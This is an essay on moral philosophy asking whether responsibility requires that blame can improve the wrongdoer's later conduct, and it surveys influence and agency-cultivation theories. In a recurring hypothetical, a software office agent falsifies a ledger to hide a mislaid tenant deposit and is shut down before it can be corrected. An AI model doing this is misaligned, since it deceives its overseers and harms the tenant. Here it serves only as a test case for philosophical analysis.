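# Whether holding a system responsible requires that blame change its future behaviour

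## What it means to hold someone responsible, and what the question asks

An agent (anything that acts) is morally responsible for something it did when praise or blame for it can be appropriate. Philosophers disagree about what makes an agent responsible. One old answer is that being responsible means being the kind of thing that praise and blame can improve. Opponents reply that blame is a response to the wrong itself, whether or not it improves the wrongdoer. For a long time the disagreement was about people, with small children and animals as borderline cases, but it now extends to software.

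Suppose three assistants, in three branches of a letting agency, each mislay a tenant's deposit and then alter the ledger to make it look as if the tenant never paid. Each tenant loses the money. Ruth, the first assistant, will be ashamed when her tenant confronts her and will not do it again. Colin will understand the complaint as well as Ruth does and could act on it if he chose, but he will shrug it off, as he has shrugged off others. The third assistant is a software agent, a program that carries out office tasks on written instructions. It changes how it works when someone points out a fault. But the complaint arrives minutes before the agency shuts the program down for good, and the agency will keep no copy of the program and no record that could shape a later one. Is each of the three responsible for falsifying the ledger?

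### What "responsible" means

All three are plainly responsible in the causal sense, which requires only that each caused the false entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the example of a hurricane, which can be to blame in this sense for a ruined harbour. All three also had the job of keeping the ledger, so each had a role responsibility, a duty that comes with a position.

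Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, shows what is still missing with the case of a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. When the host angrily asks who is responsible, an explanation of how the vase fell would not be enough, because the host wants to know whom to blame and perhaps whom to ask for the money. A guest who broke the vase out of malice is morally responsible for it, but a guest who was knocked into it by a running child is not, even though that guest's body also hit the vase. The puzzle about the three assistants concerns only moral responsibility.

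Being responsible is also different from being held responsible. Whether an agent is responsible depends on how it relates to its own conduct, while holding it responsible is something other people do when they blame it, demand an answer or punish it. A tired parent may rage at a two-year-old who is not responsible for anything. A person may also be responsible even though others have good reason not to blame them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame quotes an example from the philosopher Angela Smith, in which someone with an objectionable attitude is already reproaching herself for it and trying to change, so further reproach may have no point. The paper *Holding others responsible* also separates regarding someone as a responsible agent in general from holding them responsible for a particular piece of conduct. Colin's tenant might well do the first and decide that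 the second is pointless.

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, distinguished two kinds of plea against blame. Pleas such as "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed" concern only the particular injury and leave the person's general standing alone. "He's only a child" invites us to stop treating the person as someone from whom we can demand ordinary regard. Philosophers now call the first kind an excuse and the second an exemption, terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* credits to Gary Watson. An exemption takes the agent out of the practice of blaming altogether, rather than removing blame for one act. Ruth and Colin have neither. If the program escapes blame, that is presumably because it is exempt, as an infant is, and not because of anything particular to that afternoon.

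Blame is a negative response to an agent for a wrong it did. Portmore (2019), in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, observes that people can express blame or keep it private, and that they blame the dead as well as the living. Punishment goes further by imposing a penalty. Klampfer (2014), in *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility*, defends an account of responsibility based on effects but still distinguishes blame from its expression, because good results might justify expressing blame that nobody is justified in feeling. For example, one might scold a toddler sharply to keep her away from a stove. Unexpressed blame may have no effect on its target. A grudge that Ruth's tenant never voices will not change how Ruth keeps her ledger. So anyone who requires blame to change its target must either condemn all silent blame or apply the requirement only to expressed blame.

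David Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that a full theory needs three conceptions of responsibility. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's character or deepest commitments, so that one can call the agent cruel or generous for it. An agent is answerable for an act when it makes sense to ask what reasons the agent took to justify it. An agent is accountable when others may respond with resentment, reproach or a penalty because the agent flouted a demand that their relationship rests on.

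Shoemaker illustrates answerability and accountability with a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, George misses Martha's hints every year and brings carnations, her least favourite flowers, to their anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she finds proof that he has had several affairs and attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker takes George to be answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Angela Smith (2012), from the earlier example, replies that George's relation to his conduct is the same in both. She argues that the second failing is just much worse, and that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

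The argument over influence does not depend on who is right in that exchange, but it is mainly about accountability, or about the responses that Shoemaker classes as accountability. Calling Colin dishonest is justified if he was dishonest, even if it does no good. But reproaching him to his face or docking his pay does him some harm, and people reasonably ask what purpose that harm serves.

### What could justify blame, and where determinism comes in

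A forward-looking justification appeals to the effects of a response. On this view, the tenant should reproach Ruth because she will then keep honest ledgers. A backward-looking justification appeals to the past act, so the tenant may reproach her because she cheated him. The most familiar backward-looking idea is desert, on which a wrongdoer merits blame or punishment because of the wrong, whether or not the response does any good.

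The forward-looking kind owed much of its appeal to an old worry about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility presents Peter van Inwagen's version of the worry. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. If people deserve blame only for what is up to them, then nobody deserves any. Klampfer considers this sort of difficulty by far the most serious for accounts based on desert.

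Influence needs no such freedom, because a reproach can be one of the causes of what Ruth does next month even in a deterministic world. Tognazzini calls this the beauty of the view, a quick answer to a worry that is thousands of years old. Moritz Schlick gave this answer in 1930 and J. J. C. Smart in 1961, each treating responsibility as openness to influence. Schlick went further and denied there had ever been a real conflict. *Free Will* (Bonicalzi, 2024) explains that he thought people had confused the laws of nature, which only describe what happens, with the laws of a state, which force citizens to do what they would otherwise not do.

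The forward-looking view also makes sense of the usual excuses and exemptions. Strawson thought efficacy was the wrong sort of basis for blame, but he set out his opponents' reasoning fairly. On their view, compulsion, insanity and ignorance make condemnation inappropriate because condemnation does not generally regulate conduct well in these cases.

This reasoning persuades only people who already believe that desert requires a freedom determinism would rule out. Many compatibilists, who hold that responsibility and determinism can both be real, see no need to give up desert. They don't face the problem that the quick answer is meant to solve, so they would need other reasons to accept the forward-looking view.

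### Three readings of the requirement

The claim that blame must improve conduct can mean different things, and summaries of the forward-looking view shift between them. Tognazzini first describes its holders as saying that a responsible being is one who "can be effectively influenced" by punishment and condemnation, but in the next sentence the test is whether punishing this particular person would succeed. Strawson described the same camp as pointing to the efficacy of the practices of punishing and condemning, which is a claim about the practices in general. These are separate requirements, and the three assistants show how they differ.

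On the actual-effect reading, this blame must change this agent. Ruth then counts as responsible, while Colin and the program do not. This is strange, because Ruth and Colin both falsified the ledger with the same understanding of what they were doing, and they differ only in how they respond to blame afterwards. Klampfer's account is milder because it depends on the expected effect of blame on the agent's future behaviour, so we can apply it before seeing the actual effect. It does not help much with Colin, though, because his record gives every reason to expect no change. Klampfer is prepared to say that if blame cannot change someone's behaviour, then perhaps we ought not to blame that person.

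The capacity reading requires only that blame be able to change the agent. Colin meets this requirement, because he could take the complaint to heart but won't. (If he truly could not, he would fail it, and in real life it is often hard to tell an unwilling man from an incapable one.) The program is a harder case, because it has everything it needs to take in a criticism and work differently afterwards except the time. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it is burned before it ever touches water, and by that standard the program still has the capacity at the moment of shutdown. If "able" also means having a chance to do better, the program does not qualify. The same doubt would arise about Ruth if she had ten minutes to live, yet most people would not think her any less responsible. This suggests that a capacity reading should not require a chance to do better.

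On the practice reading, the practice of blaming must improve conduct overall, whatever a single reproach achieves. Manuel Vargas's "agency cultivation model" is the best-known recent account that justifies the whole system of blaming by the abilities it fosters. Ruth and Colin are both responsible on this reading, because blaming competent adults who cheat may well do good in general, and a practice that excused people for being stubborn would teach them to be stubborn. Whether the program is responsible depends on which practice one has in mind and whose conduct counts. Blaming doomed programs might make software companies more careful, but the improvement would then be in the companies' conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection to forward-looking theories from R. Jay Wallace, that a concern with good outcomes extends to anyone our responses might influence,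 while blame is directed at the one who did wrong.

The remaining answer is that blame need not have any effect. Strawson's followers and defenders of desert both hold, in different forms, that blame is a response to what the agent did and the attitude it showed in doing it. Ruth and Colin are then equally responsible, and the time of the shutdown is irrelevant. Whether the program's altering of the ledger was the kind of wrong that warrants blame depends on whether it understood that it was cheating someone and had any attitude towards the tenant. Someone who thinks it did can blame it after the shutdown, but someone who thinks it did not should not blame it, even if it were to run for another ten years and improve with every complaint.

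People can mix these answers, and many probably do. Someone can think that Colin is fully responsible and also that shouting at him is pointless. On this view, holding someone responsible, or doing so loudly, makes sense only if it has an effect, but a person can be responsible whether or not blame would affect them. The classic influence theory rules out this combination because, on that theory, to be responsible is to be a useful target of praise and blame.

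### Why the question now comes up for machines

When only people could respond to reproach, it made little difference whether being responsible was the same as being open to reproach, because nearly everyone who met one condition met the other. The question matters more now that some software can respond too. An assistant built on a language model (a program trained to produce and act on text) will commonly admit the fault, apologise and handle the next step differently when told it has treated a customer unfairly.

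According to the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophers would not call the computer technologies of the time moral agents if that implied moral responsibility. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed a halfway position in 2004. They compared artificial agents to dogs, which can be the source of good or bad deeds and which their owners correct without thinking them morally responsible. People could hold a badly behaved program accountable in the same way, by modifying or deleting it. This is a much weaker sense of "accountable" than Shoemaker's, because it involves no resentment and makes no demand the program could understand.

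A spam filter changes what it lets through when a user marks a message as junk, so correction improves it quite reliably, yet hardly anyone would say that the filter is responsible for yesterday's junk. A defender of the influence view can reply that the filter registers an error, not a reproach. The functional view already includes this reply, since it counts as responsible any system that can process the fact that others are holding it responsible and adjust accordingly. The letting agency's program may pass that test if it can take the tenant's complaint as a complaint and not just as a signal to change an entry. It is a further question whether the program must also grasp what is wrong with cheating a tenant, and the answer determines whether it belongs with Ruth and Colin or with the filter.

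## The view that to be responsible is to be open to influence

The influence theory was developed with people in mind, long before software could respond to a complaint. Most of its defenders wanted to know what "responsible" could still mean if determinism is true. They began by observing that teachers, parents and employers routinely scold people who might do better next time and make allowances for people whom scolding would not change. The theory counts only the first group as responsible.

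### Sidgwick and Schlick

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick asked what a determinist could mean by calling someone responsible. He granted that the ordinary ideas of merit, demerit and responsibility assume free will, but he thought a determinist could give "responsible" another clear sense. To say that a man is responsible for a harmful act would mean that it is right to punish him for it, mainly so that fear of punishment keeps him and others from doing similar things. Sidgwick called this the only suitable meaning from a utilitarian point of view, which judges acts by the happiness they produce.

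Sidgwick treated praise the same way. In a passage that Klampfer quotes, he tells the utilitarian to consider mainly "the usefulness of the praise" and not the usefulness of the quality that earns it. The two can differ greatly. Feeding a baby is vital, but nearly all parents would do it anyway, so praising them for it achieves little. Praising an employee who admits an expensive mistake may achieve a good deal, because the temptation to hide such mistakes is strong.

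Sidgwick did not expect this change of meaning to make much practical difference. He thought social order already forced people to treat legal punishment as a way to deter and reform, and that punishment with no preventive purpose would be "a purely useless evil". He also considered the worry that determinists would stop feeling remorse and so lose a reason to improve. He replied that people take at least as much trouble over their bodily and intellectual defects, which cause them no remorse, as over their moral faults. A man could therefore dislike his bad temper and work on it without remorse, as he might work on a bad back. This is only Sidgwick's impression of how people behave, though not an unreasonable one.

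Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, went further in 1930. He wrote that the question of who is responsible concerns "the correct point of application of the motive", in the translation quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He meant this literally. Bonicalzi explains that he believed in a law of motivation, under which people always choose the option they find most pleasant to contemplate at the time. A child may give a friend the bigger piece of cake because imagining the friend's disappointment spoils the thought of keeping it. The prospect of punishment similarly makes a tempting option less pleasant to think about. On this view, asking who is responsible for a theft means asking whose motives we would have to change to prevent the next one.

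This account handles the usual excuses and exemptions in the way Strawson later described. If a robber forces a cashier at gunpoint to open the safe, we blame the robber, not the cashier, because society needs to change the robber's conduct. Someone with a serious mental illness is exempt because threats and promises would not influence them. Schlick also explained why nobody punishes a great-grandparent whose conduct may have passed a vicious tendency down the family. According to Campbell's *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (1951), Schlick's reasons were that nobody can determine how much such remote causes contributed and that they are generally out of reach.

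Schlick also answered the worry that determinism rules out responsibility by arguing that responsibility requires choices to have causes. If a choice had no cause, he argued, no threat or reward could affect it, and the chooser would have no more control over it than a person acting under compulsion. Bonicalzi notes that Karl Popper found it absurd to suppose that there is nothing between determinism and pure chance. Popper seems right, since a choice might have causes that make it likely without guaranteeing it. But this does little to weaken the influence theory, because blame that only makes honesty more likely still influences behaviour.

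Campbell regretted that Schlick never gave a single precise definition of his view, so he supplied one: a man is morally responsible for an act if reward and punishment can affect his motives for it in a way that improves his future behaviour. Campbell thought this plainly conflicted with ordinary usage. Punishment can train dogs, he argued, but nobody holds them morally responsible, and historians often hold the dead morally responsible even though punishment cannot affect them. He considered a softer version on which it is enough that reward and punishment could *in principle* affect the motive, but he did not think Schlick could accept it, because he took the whole point of Schlick's theory to be control over future conduct.

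Bonicalzi thinks Schlick needs only the softer version. Schlick held that what matters about a statement is whether it could be tested in theory, even if nobody can test it yet, and Bonicalzi reads his view of punishment the same way. Schlick's remark that remote causes are "out of reach" somewhat favours Campbell's reading of the text. But the softer version is the better theory, because it doesn't make someone's responsibility depend on whether the police happen to catch them.

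### Smart's two boys and Arneson's definition

The theory's best-known example comes from J. J. C. Smart's 1961 paper, and *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson 2019) quotes it at length. Two boys neglect their schoolwork. Tommy is so stupid that threats, promises and punishments don't affect whether he does it again. The other boy is lazy, and they do affect him. Smart allows that the lazy boy's environment may fully determine whether he does his homework. But the schoolmaster's threats are part of that environment, so there is a practical reason to hold the lazy boy responsible, but not Tommy, whether or not determinism is true.

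According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart also held that blame combines a negative grading of the behaviour, which he called "dispraise", with an ascription of responsibility. To ascribe responsibility is to take the person to be someone who would have refrained if given a motive to. A teacher can give Tommy's spelling a low mark without blaming him, because no motive would have improved it. When the teacher blames the lazy boy, the teacher also thinks he would have done the work if, for example, he would otherwise have missed a football match.

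Strictly, Smart's test concerns what the boy would have done with a different motive, while the punishment that follows is meant to give him such a motive in future. So Colin, the letting agent's assistant who shrugs off every complaint, passes the test if he would have kept an honest ledger under threat of dismissal, even though the tenant's reproach will not change how he behaves. On Jefferson's stricter summary of Smart, ascribing responsibility and blaming are justified if they improve the agent's behaviour. On that version, the tenant has no good reason to blame Colin.

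Richard Arneson revised Smart's account in 2003, and Klampfer quotes his definition. To call an agent responsible for an act is to say that she is a fit object of praise or blame, reward or punishment, depending on the quality of the act. She is fit because she is influenceable, meaning that praising, blaming, rewarding or punishing her for the act "would improve the future by affecting the likelihood" that she will act similarly again.

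Arneson's definition requires the improvement to come through the agent's own later conduct, so frightening other people into good behaviour does not count, although Sidgwick had included it. Arneson also wrote "would" and not "could", which puts his definition closer to the actual-effect reading than to the capacity reading. Finally, an agent is influenceable with respect to a particular act, so a man might be open to criticism about his driving but not about how he treats his brother.

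Arneson was also more willing than Smart to keep the emotions that go with blame. Smart wanted to get rid of any feeling he thought rested on a leftover belief in free will. According to Jefferson, Arneson holds that such feelings may be worth having for their effects, even if Smart was right that they involve a mistake. This makes the theory easier to accept, since a tenant's resentment may influence Ruth more than a calm statement that she could have acted better.

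### What the theory avoids

Klampfer argues for an account based on effects largely by raising problems for accounts based on desert. The first is that desert seems to require free will, whereas influence works even in a deterministic world. Sidgwick had already argued in *Methods of Ethics* that retributive justice, strictly taken, implies free will, because it rewards merit only on the basis of the past. Compatibilists who believe in desert deny that it is incompatible with determinism.

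Klampfer also objects that nobody can measure desert. Suppose people deserve praise or blame only for the effort they freely make. How much effort they make depends partly on temperament and upbringing, which nobody earns. We can't tell how much of a shop assistant's honesty comes from effort rather than a lucky childhood, so we can't say what the assistant deserves. Klampfer thinks the effects of praise and blame are easier to discover, at least in principle.

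Klampfer is right that whether blame would influence someone is a more ordinary kind of question than the one it replaces, which may be impossible to answer. A company could reprimand some of its careless drivers, leave similar ones alone and count the accidents. But a manager with one driver in the office still has to guess what a reprimand will do to that driver. People also mostly haven't found out whether praise and blame improve conduct, and Klampfer admits in a footnote that this is still in dispute.

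Luck is another difficulty for the idea that blame is deserved. One driver swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian, and a second driver would have done the same with worse luck. Klampfer thinks people blame the first more because they wrongly infer that he is the worse person. On an influence theory, there is no reason to treat the two differently if a reprimand would be equally effective on both. But luck is a problem for influence theories too, because whether a person takes criticism well depends partly on a temperament and an upbringing that they did not choose.

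Klampfer also discusses dilemmas in which every option is wrong. For example, a doctor may have promised the last dose of a drug to each of two patients. On a fairly popular view, she does wrong whichever patient she treats, and she ought to blame herself. Klampfer calls such self-blame pathological. He says that no amount of blame can improve what people do in future dilemmas of this kind, so on his account she is not responsible in the sense that makes blame appropriate.

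This verdict on the doctor seems right, but one can reach it without the influence theory. Klampfer describes an argument from Byron Williston that a person of good character who faces a dilemma may do wrong and still not be blameworthy, because her choice does not come from bad values. Someone who believes in desert can say the same. If the doctor got into the dilemma by promising too freely, blame might do some good by making her more careful with promises, but it would then be blame for the promising.

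Klampfer's last example concerns harms that several people cause together. If one man poisons a victim and another shoots him, and either act alone would have killed him, each man seems fully liable for murder. Klampfer thinks desert accounts have trouble here because they require each person's blame to match his share in causing the harm, and the shares then add up to more than one death. On an account based on effects, we can ask separately what blaming each man would achieve, so we don't have to divide blame into shares. This is probably the weakest example on his list, because a believer in desert can deny that blame is a fixed quantity and say that both men deserve the full blame for murder.

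Campbell objected that the theory does not match what people ordinarily mean by "responsible". He pointed out, for instance, that people make allowances for a criminal who had a terrible upbringing, though there is no reason to think such a person is harder to influence than others. Klampfer responds to this kind of objection by arguing that ordinary judgments are too muddled to serve as a test. He cites research by Joshua Knobe and John Doris showing that people judge differently depending on whether the description of a case is abstract or concrete, and on whether the wrongdoer is a friend or a stranger. People also treat overwhelming emotion as a partial excuse for bad behaviour but give no less credit for good behaviour that comes from it.

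These findings weaken an argument that rests on common usage alone, but they don't show that every ordinary distinction is arbitrary. Making allowances for a brutal childhood looks much less arbitrary than favouring one's friends. A defender of the influence view can either find some effect that would justify the allowance or say that people should stop making it. Klampfer is openly a revisionist, so he could accept the second answer.

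### Whether blame can influence someone, and whether it is worthwhile

So far "open to influence" has covered two ideas, which an invented example can separate. Two lorry drivers, A and B, each skip a brake check and sign the form saying they did it. They know equally well what they are doing, and both do it to get home early. If nobody says anything, each has a 60% chance of doing it again. A repeat offence does 100 units of harm on average, and a reproach from the manager does 5, counting the manager's lost time and the driver's distress. The reproach would cut A's chance of repeating the offence to 20%, but B's only to 58%.

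For A, the reproach lowers the expected cost of a repetition from 60 to 20. The reproach itself costs 5, so the net gain is 35. For B, the same reproach lowers the expected cost from 60 to 58, so the net loss is 3.

Blame can influence B slightly, but blaming B is not worthwhile. Blame influences a driver for the better if it lowers the chance of a repetition at all. It is worthwhile only if the drop in that chance, multiplied by the harm a repetition would do, is greater than the harm blaming would do. With these figures, the drop has to be more than five percentage points, and for B it is two.

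Whether blaming B is worthwhile also depends on facts unrelated to B. If the company bought heavier lorries and a repetition cost 400, the same two-point drop would save 8, and blaming B would bring a net gain of 3. It would be very strange if a change in the fleet made B responsible for last Tuesday's missed check, which is a good reason not to define responsibility by whether blame is worthwhile.

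Sidgwick's determinist defines a responsible person as someone it is right to punish, which for a utilitarian depends on all the harms and benefits of punishing him. By that definition, B is not responsible unless punishing him would frighten enough other drivers into checking their brakes. Schlick's formula leaves out the harms, and B is clearly the person whose motives would have to change, so Schlick is nearer to the question of whether blame can have an influence. But he treats "Who is responsible?" and "Whom should we punish?" as the same question, so he cannot say that B is responsible but not worth punishing.

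Smart's test is also about influence, but the test is whether any kind of motive would have changed what the person did. If a camera in the yard would have made B check the brakes, then B is responsible, no matter how little he cares what the manager thinks of him.

Arneson's definition is harder to apply. It requires that blame "would improve the future", but reproaching B makes the future worse by 3. Taken literally, the definition implies that B is not influenceable. But the word "influenceability" suggests that Arneson meant only the change in B's conduct, which is a small improvement, and on that reading B is influenceable. Only the second reading excludes the price of heavier lorries.

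On Klampfer's own formula, an agent is responsible for an act if and only if praising, blaming, rewarding or punishing her for it would have good consequences by improving future moral performance, both hers and other people's. Suppose the manager reproaches B in front of the other drivers, and this saves an expected 10 in missed checks among them. The total saving is then 12, which exceeds the unchanged cost of 5, so B is responsible after all. B's responsibility can therefore depend on whether other people witness the reproach.

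The formula also affects how much blame each driver should get. Suppose a formal warning costs 20 and would cut B's chance of a repetition to 30%, saving 30, for a net gain of 10. The same warning would cut A's chance to 15%, for a net gain of 25, which is less than the 35 from the mild reproach. So the manager should reproach A mildly and formally warn B, though they did the same thing for the same reason. Klampfer accepts that his account may require more blame for the more resistant of two equal wrongdoers. He points out that courts already give rather different sentences for similar offences, though many people regard this as a fault in the courts.

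Milam's *Get Smart* (2021) treats responsibility and when to blame as separate questions from the start. It equates responsibility with influenceability. Its account of blame is act-consequentialist, meaning that whether a particular act of blaming is right depends on its consequences. Applied to the lorry drivers, the theory implies that B is responsible, because blame can influence him a little, but that the manager would be wrong to reproach him, because doing so produces a net loss of 3. Something similar is true of Colin, as long as blame could move him at least slightly.

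Milam defends the theory against six common concerns. Three are about the consequentialist part, which critics say would permit blaming innocents, would permit manipulation and other objectionable influence, and fails to capture intuitions about desert. The other three are about influenceability, which critics say is unsophisticated, is counterintuitive, and makes ascriptions of responsibility depend on judgments about permissible blame. Dividing the theory into two parts helps most with the last concern, because the manager can decide whether B is responsible without first deciding whether to reproach him.

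Once the decision to blame has its own justification, the influence theorist has to explain why responsibility should have anything to do with influence. Jefferson describes a hybrid theory, on which consequences decide only how to treat people who are responsible on some other ground, such as having understood what they were doing. On such a theory A and B could be equally responsible, which is what most people would say about two drivers who knowingly signed the same false form. Jefferson prefers to keep the connection between responsibility and influence, because it ties being responsible to the purpose of holding people responsible. That is an attraction, but it requires a better account of the purpose than making a driver less likely to skip the next brake check, since a camera in the yard might do that more easily.

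## The view that blame builds the ability to act on moral reasons

Several philosophers now think that the purpose of blame is to build and maintain the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which they call moral agency. A camera in the lorry yard would get driver B to check his brakes, but it would do less for him on the road, where he might notice a worn tyre that nobody had told him to check and have to decide whether to stop. There he needs to recognise that other people's safety counts against getting home early, and to act on that reason when nobody is watching.

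Unlike the older influence theory, these agency-cultivation views aim at more than better behaviour. They also adopt the practice reading, so an individual reproach need not be worthwhile. For Jefferson, the practice is justified if it makes us more moral overall than alternative practices would. The manager's reproach to B, which cost slightly more than it saved, could still be appropriate, because a practice that includes some wasted reproaches may do better than one in which managers work out the expected benefit before each reproach.

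One could make either change without the other. A government that fines speeding drivers to deter others from speeding is justifying a whole practice, but it wants only better driving. A mother who considers what one conversation will teach her son is weighing a single act, even though she cares about his moral agency.

Arneson had already made room for resentment because of its effects. In Jefferson's account, the effects of the practice as a whole justify the kind of response Ruth's tenant makes, so the tenant need not have those effects in mind. The tenant would instead look back to judge what Ruth did and what attitude she showed. Jefferson compares this with Peter Railton's idea that people may do more good if they don't aim at it every time they act. Jefferson accepts that whether people improve more this way is an empirical question, and thinks that if our present ways of blaming turn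 out not to foster moral agency, we should drop them where we can.

### A practice with a purpose and a separate test for agents

Manuel Vargas sets out the agency cultivation model in *Building Better Beings* (2013), starting with how people come to accept norms. A new clerk may keep accurate accounts only to avoid angering her manager. After a few years, she may feel uneasy about a false entry even if nobody could ever find it. Vargas thinks praise and blame cause much of this change, and that the self-government they produce is valuable enough to justify the practice.

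Vargas defines a responsible agent by its capacities, not by whether blame would improve it. The agent must have such things as beliefs, plans and a rough idea of what will follow from an action. It must also be able to detect the moral considerations at stake and govern its conduct by them. An agent that noticed and acted on those considerations had this ability, and so did one that failed to, if it would have noticed and acted on them in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations.

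Suppose we could take the afternoon when Colin falsified the ledger and rerun it a hundred times with small changes. In some reruns he has slept better, and in others the tenant is a neighbour. If he keeps an honest ledger in 70 of the hundred reruns, we can fairly say that he could have kept one that day, but this is much harder to say if he does so in only two.

Vargas gives no figure for the proportion and no exact rule for which situations are similar enough. He thinks both should be set where an ideal, fully informed observer would set them to best cultivate moral agency. The extremes are clearly bad. If only situations identical in every detail count as similar, and determinism is true, Colin cheats in all of them, and we could never blame anyone for a lapse. If one honest rerun in a hundred is enough, practically everybody can do everything they morally should.

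So the definition of a responsible agent depends partly on the purpose of blame. That purpose determines how much ability an agent needs, and Colin counts as responsible if he has that much, whether or not this particular reproach would work on him.

Vargas also treats these abilities as belonging to a person in a set of circumstances, as Holroyd explains in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*. One of Vargas's examples is stereotype threat, a proposed effect in which a reminder of a stereotype causes stress and makes people perform worse. Surroundings might similarly dull someone's sense of what others need. On this view, a person can be a responsible agent in her own office but not in a strange and confusing setting. This is different from being a responsible agent who has an excuse.

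Victoria McGeer has objected, as Jefferson reports it, that the good effects of the whole practice of blame might justify blaming someone who fails Vargas's test for being responsible.

### Why a lapse is not like a racehorse's bad day

People who pass the test raise a further question, which McGeer and Philip Pettit (2015) called the hard problem of responsibility. A champion racehorse that is able to win will sometimes run badly. Its trainer may be disappointed and look for a cause, but it would be silly to condemn the horse. Now suppose Ruth would have kept honest books on 95 of 100 afternoons much like the one when she cheated. She had the ability to be honest but didn't use it that time, and we need to explain why this isn't just a bad day like the horse's. Saying that she could have done better doesn't explain it, because the horse could have done better too.

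McGeer and Pettit begin with the ability to notice reasons and act on them, which most theories require. Ruth uses it when she sees for herself that the tenant needs the deposit back. But she is also sensitive to an audience, the people, present or imagined, whose judgement of her conduct matters to her. She can picture the tenant asking for an explanation and realise that she has none. A horse can't consider how it would justify itself, though it may respond to its trainer's voice.

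Being sensitive to an audience makes people more sensitive to reasons. Someone who expects to explain herself will look for the considerations other people are likely to raise, and after enough of these conversations she may start to see them unprompted. McGeer and Pettit compare this with the immune system, which can fight diseases it has already encountered and also develop defences against new ones. For example, a visitor to a foreign country may not know that a casual remark is insulting there. She can still respond indirectly to this reason for not making it, because she would soon learn from a few annoyed looks.

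Blame helps maintain this ability. When the tenant says that Ruth should have known better, the tenant treats her as someone who can meet the demand, and that helps her to meet it. McGeer and Pettit say that people can "capacitate" each other in this way.

Smart saw blame mainly as an incentive. The schoolmaster's threat gives the lazy boy an incentive to work, but it need not help him understand why he should. Similarly, if driver B's manager takes £50 off his pay for every missed check, B has a reason to check that lasts only as long as the fines do. If the manager instead asks what B would have said to the family of someone he had run over, B may see a reason he had overlooked, and he can still act on it at a firm that has no fines.

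Most real reproaches probably both condition behaviour and build the ability to act on moral reasons. People like to be well thought of, and Holroyd notes that on this account we may care about an audience's expectations partly for what we gain by meeting them. The philosopher Dane Leigh Gogoshin goes further, claiming that blame only conditions behaviour. It would then not build the ability that McGeer and Pettit say it does.

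Their answer gives the tenant a reason to reproach Ruth that nobody has for reproaching a horse, but it less clearly justifies condemning her. A coach who tells a sprinter after a poor race that she is much better than that may help her run faster, but isn't accusing her of anything. McGeer and Pettit could reply that the demand on Ruth concerns how she treats other people. That is true, but then some of the justification comes from what Ruth did to the tenant, not from what the reproach will do for Ruth.

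Whether someone is a responsible agent can also depend on which audience counts. Holroyd discusses Bert, a philosopher of the later twentieth century who always writes "he" for people in general. Everyone he knows does the same, and the few feminist thinkers who object are on the margins of the profession. For Vargas, Bert probably isn't a responsible agent in this matter, because his surroundings keep him from noticing that there is anything to consider. On the version of McGeer and Pettit's view that Holroyd defends, Bert may well be a responsible agent, since a critic could bring him to see that there is.

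Holroyd prefers this verdict, partly because people learn about overlooked wrongs when others object to them. Holroyd cites Cheshire Calhoun's argument that excusing moral ignorance stops moral knowledge from growing. Another worry about the alternative is that people may lack responsible agency much of the time, because they are often ignorant of some moral reason or affected by something around them.

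But Bert's real colleagues would never have raised the matter. He counts as responsible only if his audience includes critics he could in principle meet but never will. If that is enough, nearly any adult can respond to nearly any moral reason, because a sufficiently patient critic could teach them. Bert then looks no different from a colleague who understood the objection and ignored it. Holroyd can still distinguish the two by how we respond to them. One response to moral ignorance that Holroyd discusses is Miranda Fricker's "moral disappointment", which is milder than blame and seems about right for Bert.

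### Defining a responsible agent by what blame can develop

Jefferson still defines responsibility in terms of influence, but the influence must be on moral agency. On this definition, an agent is responsible if it can develop or maintain moral agency through being held responsible by others. Campbell's objection that punishment can train dogs is then much weaker, because nobody expects a dog that learns not to steal chops to understand why stealing them is wrong.

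The definition concerns the practice in general, not each occasion. Colin may ignore the tenant because he has no respect for tenants. If other people's reproaches could still improve his understanding of what he owes others, he is a responsible agent and can be blameworthy for the false ledger. Maintaining moral agency matters as well as developing it. Ruth may have nothing new to learn about honesty, but she may stay honest partly because she knows that people will expect her to answer for what she does.

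Someone objected to Jefferson that a person of great moral wisdom might still have faults but be unable to develop further. The definition seems to forbid blaming such a person for doing wrong, which is hard to believe. Jefferson doubts that anyone like this could exist, because a person who commits an avoidable wrong still has some wisdom or self-control to gain. If the person fails only in extremely demanding situations, blame would be inappropriate anyway. This is a reasonable answer about human beings, though it assumes that they can always improve morally. Jefferson accepts that anyone the practice could never affect is exempt, including psychopaths if they really can't grasp moral demands, and even the dead.

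Responsibility comes in degrees on this account, because moral agency does. The degree depends on how far the agent can recognise moral reasons and be moved by them. Jefferson points out that if it depended on how much blame would improve the agent, children would be more responsible than adults, since a talking-to may change a six-year-old for life but have hardly any effect on a man of fifty.

That fits what most people think about children, but it makes the definition less unified than it looks. Openness to development determines whether someone is a responsible agent, while the ability to act on moral reasons determines how responsible they are. Vargas tests for much the same ability directly. Jefferson could answer that ability and openness go together, since only someone who already grasps a few moral reasons can learn more from a reproach. This is probably true of most people, but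 it leaves unclear why the definition should mention openness when so much seems to depend on ability.

### The child who gets a scolding

Jefferson gives the example of Jane, a child who has kicked another child, Jimmy. Her parent tells her off, asks how she would feel if someone did the same to her, and takes away her half hour of computer games. Most people would say that the parent is right to scold Jane and that Jane isn't fully responsible for the kick. The three theories reconcile these judgements in different ways.

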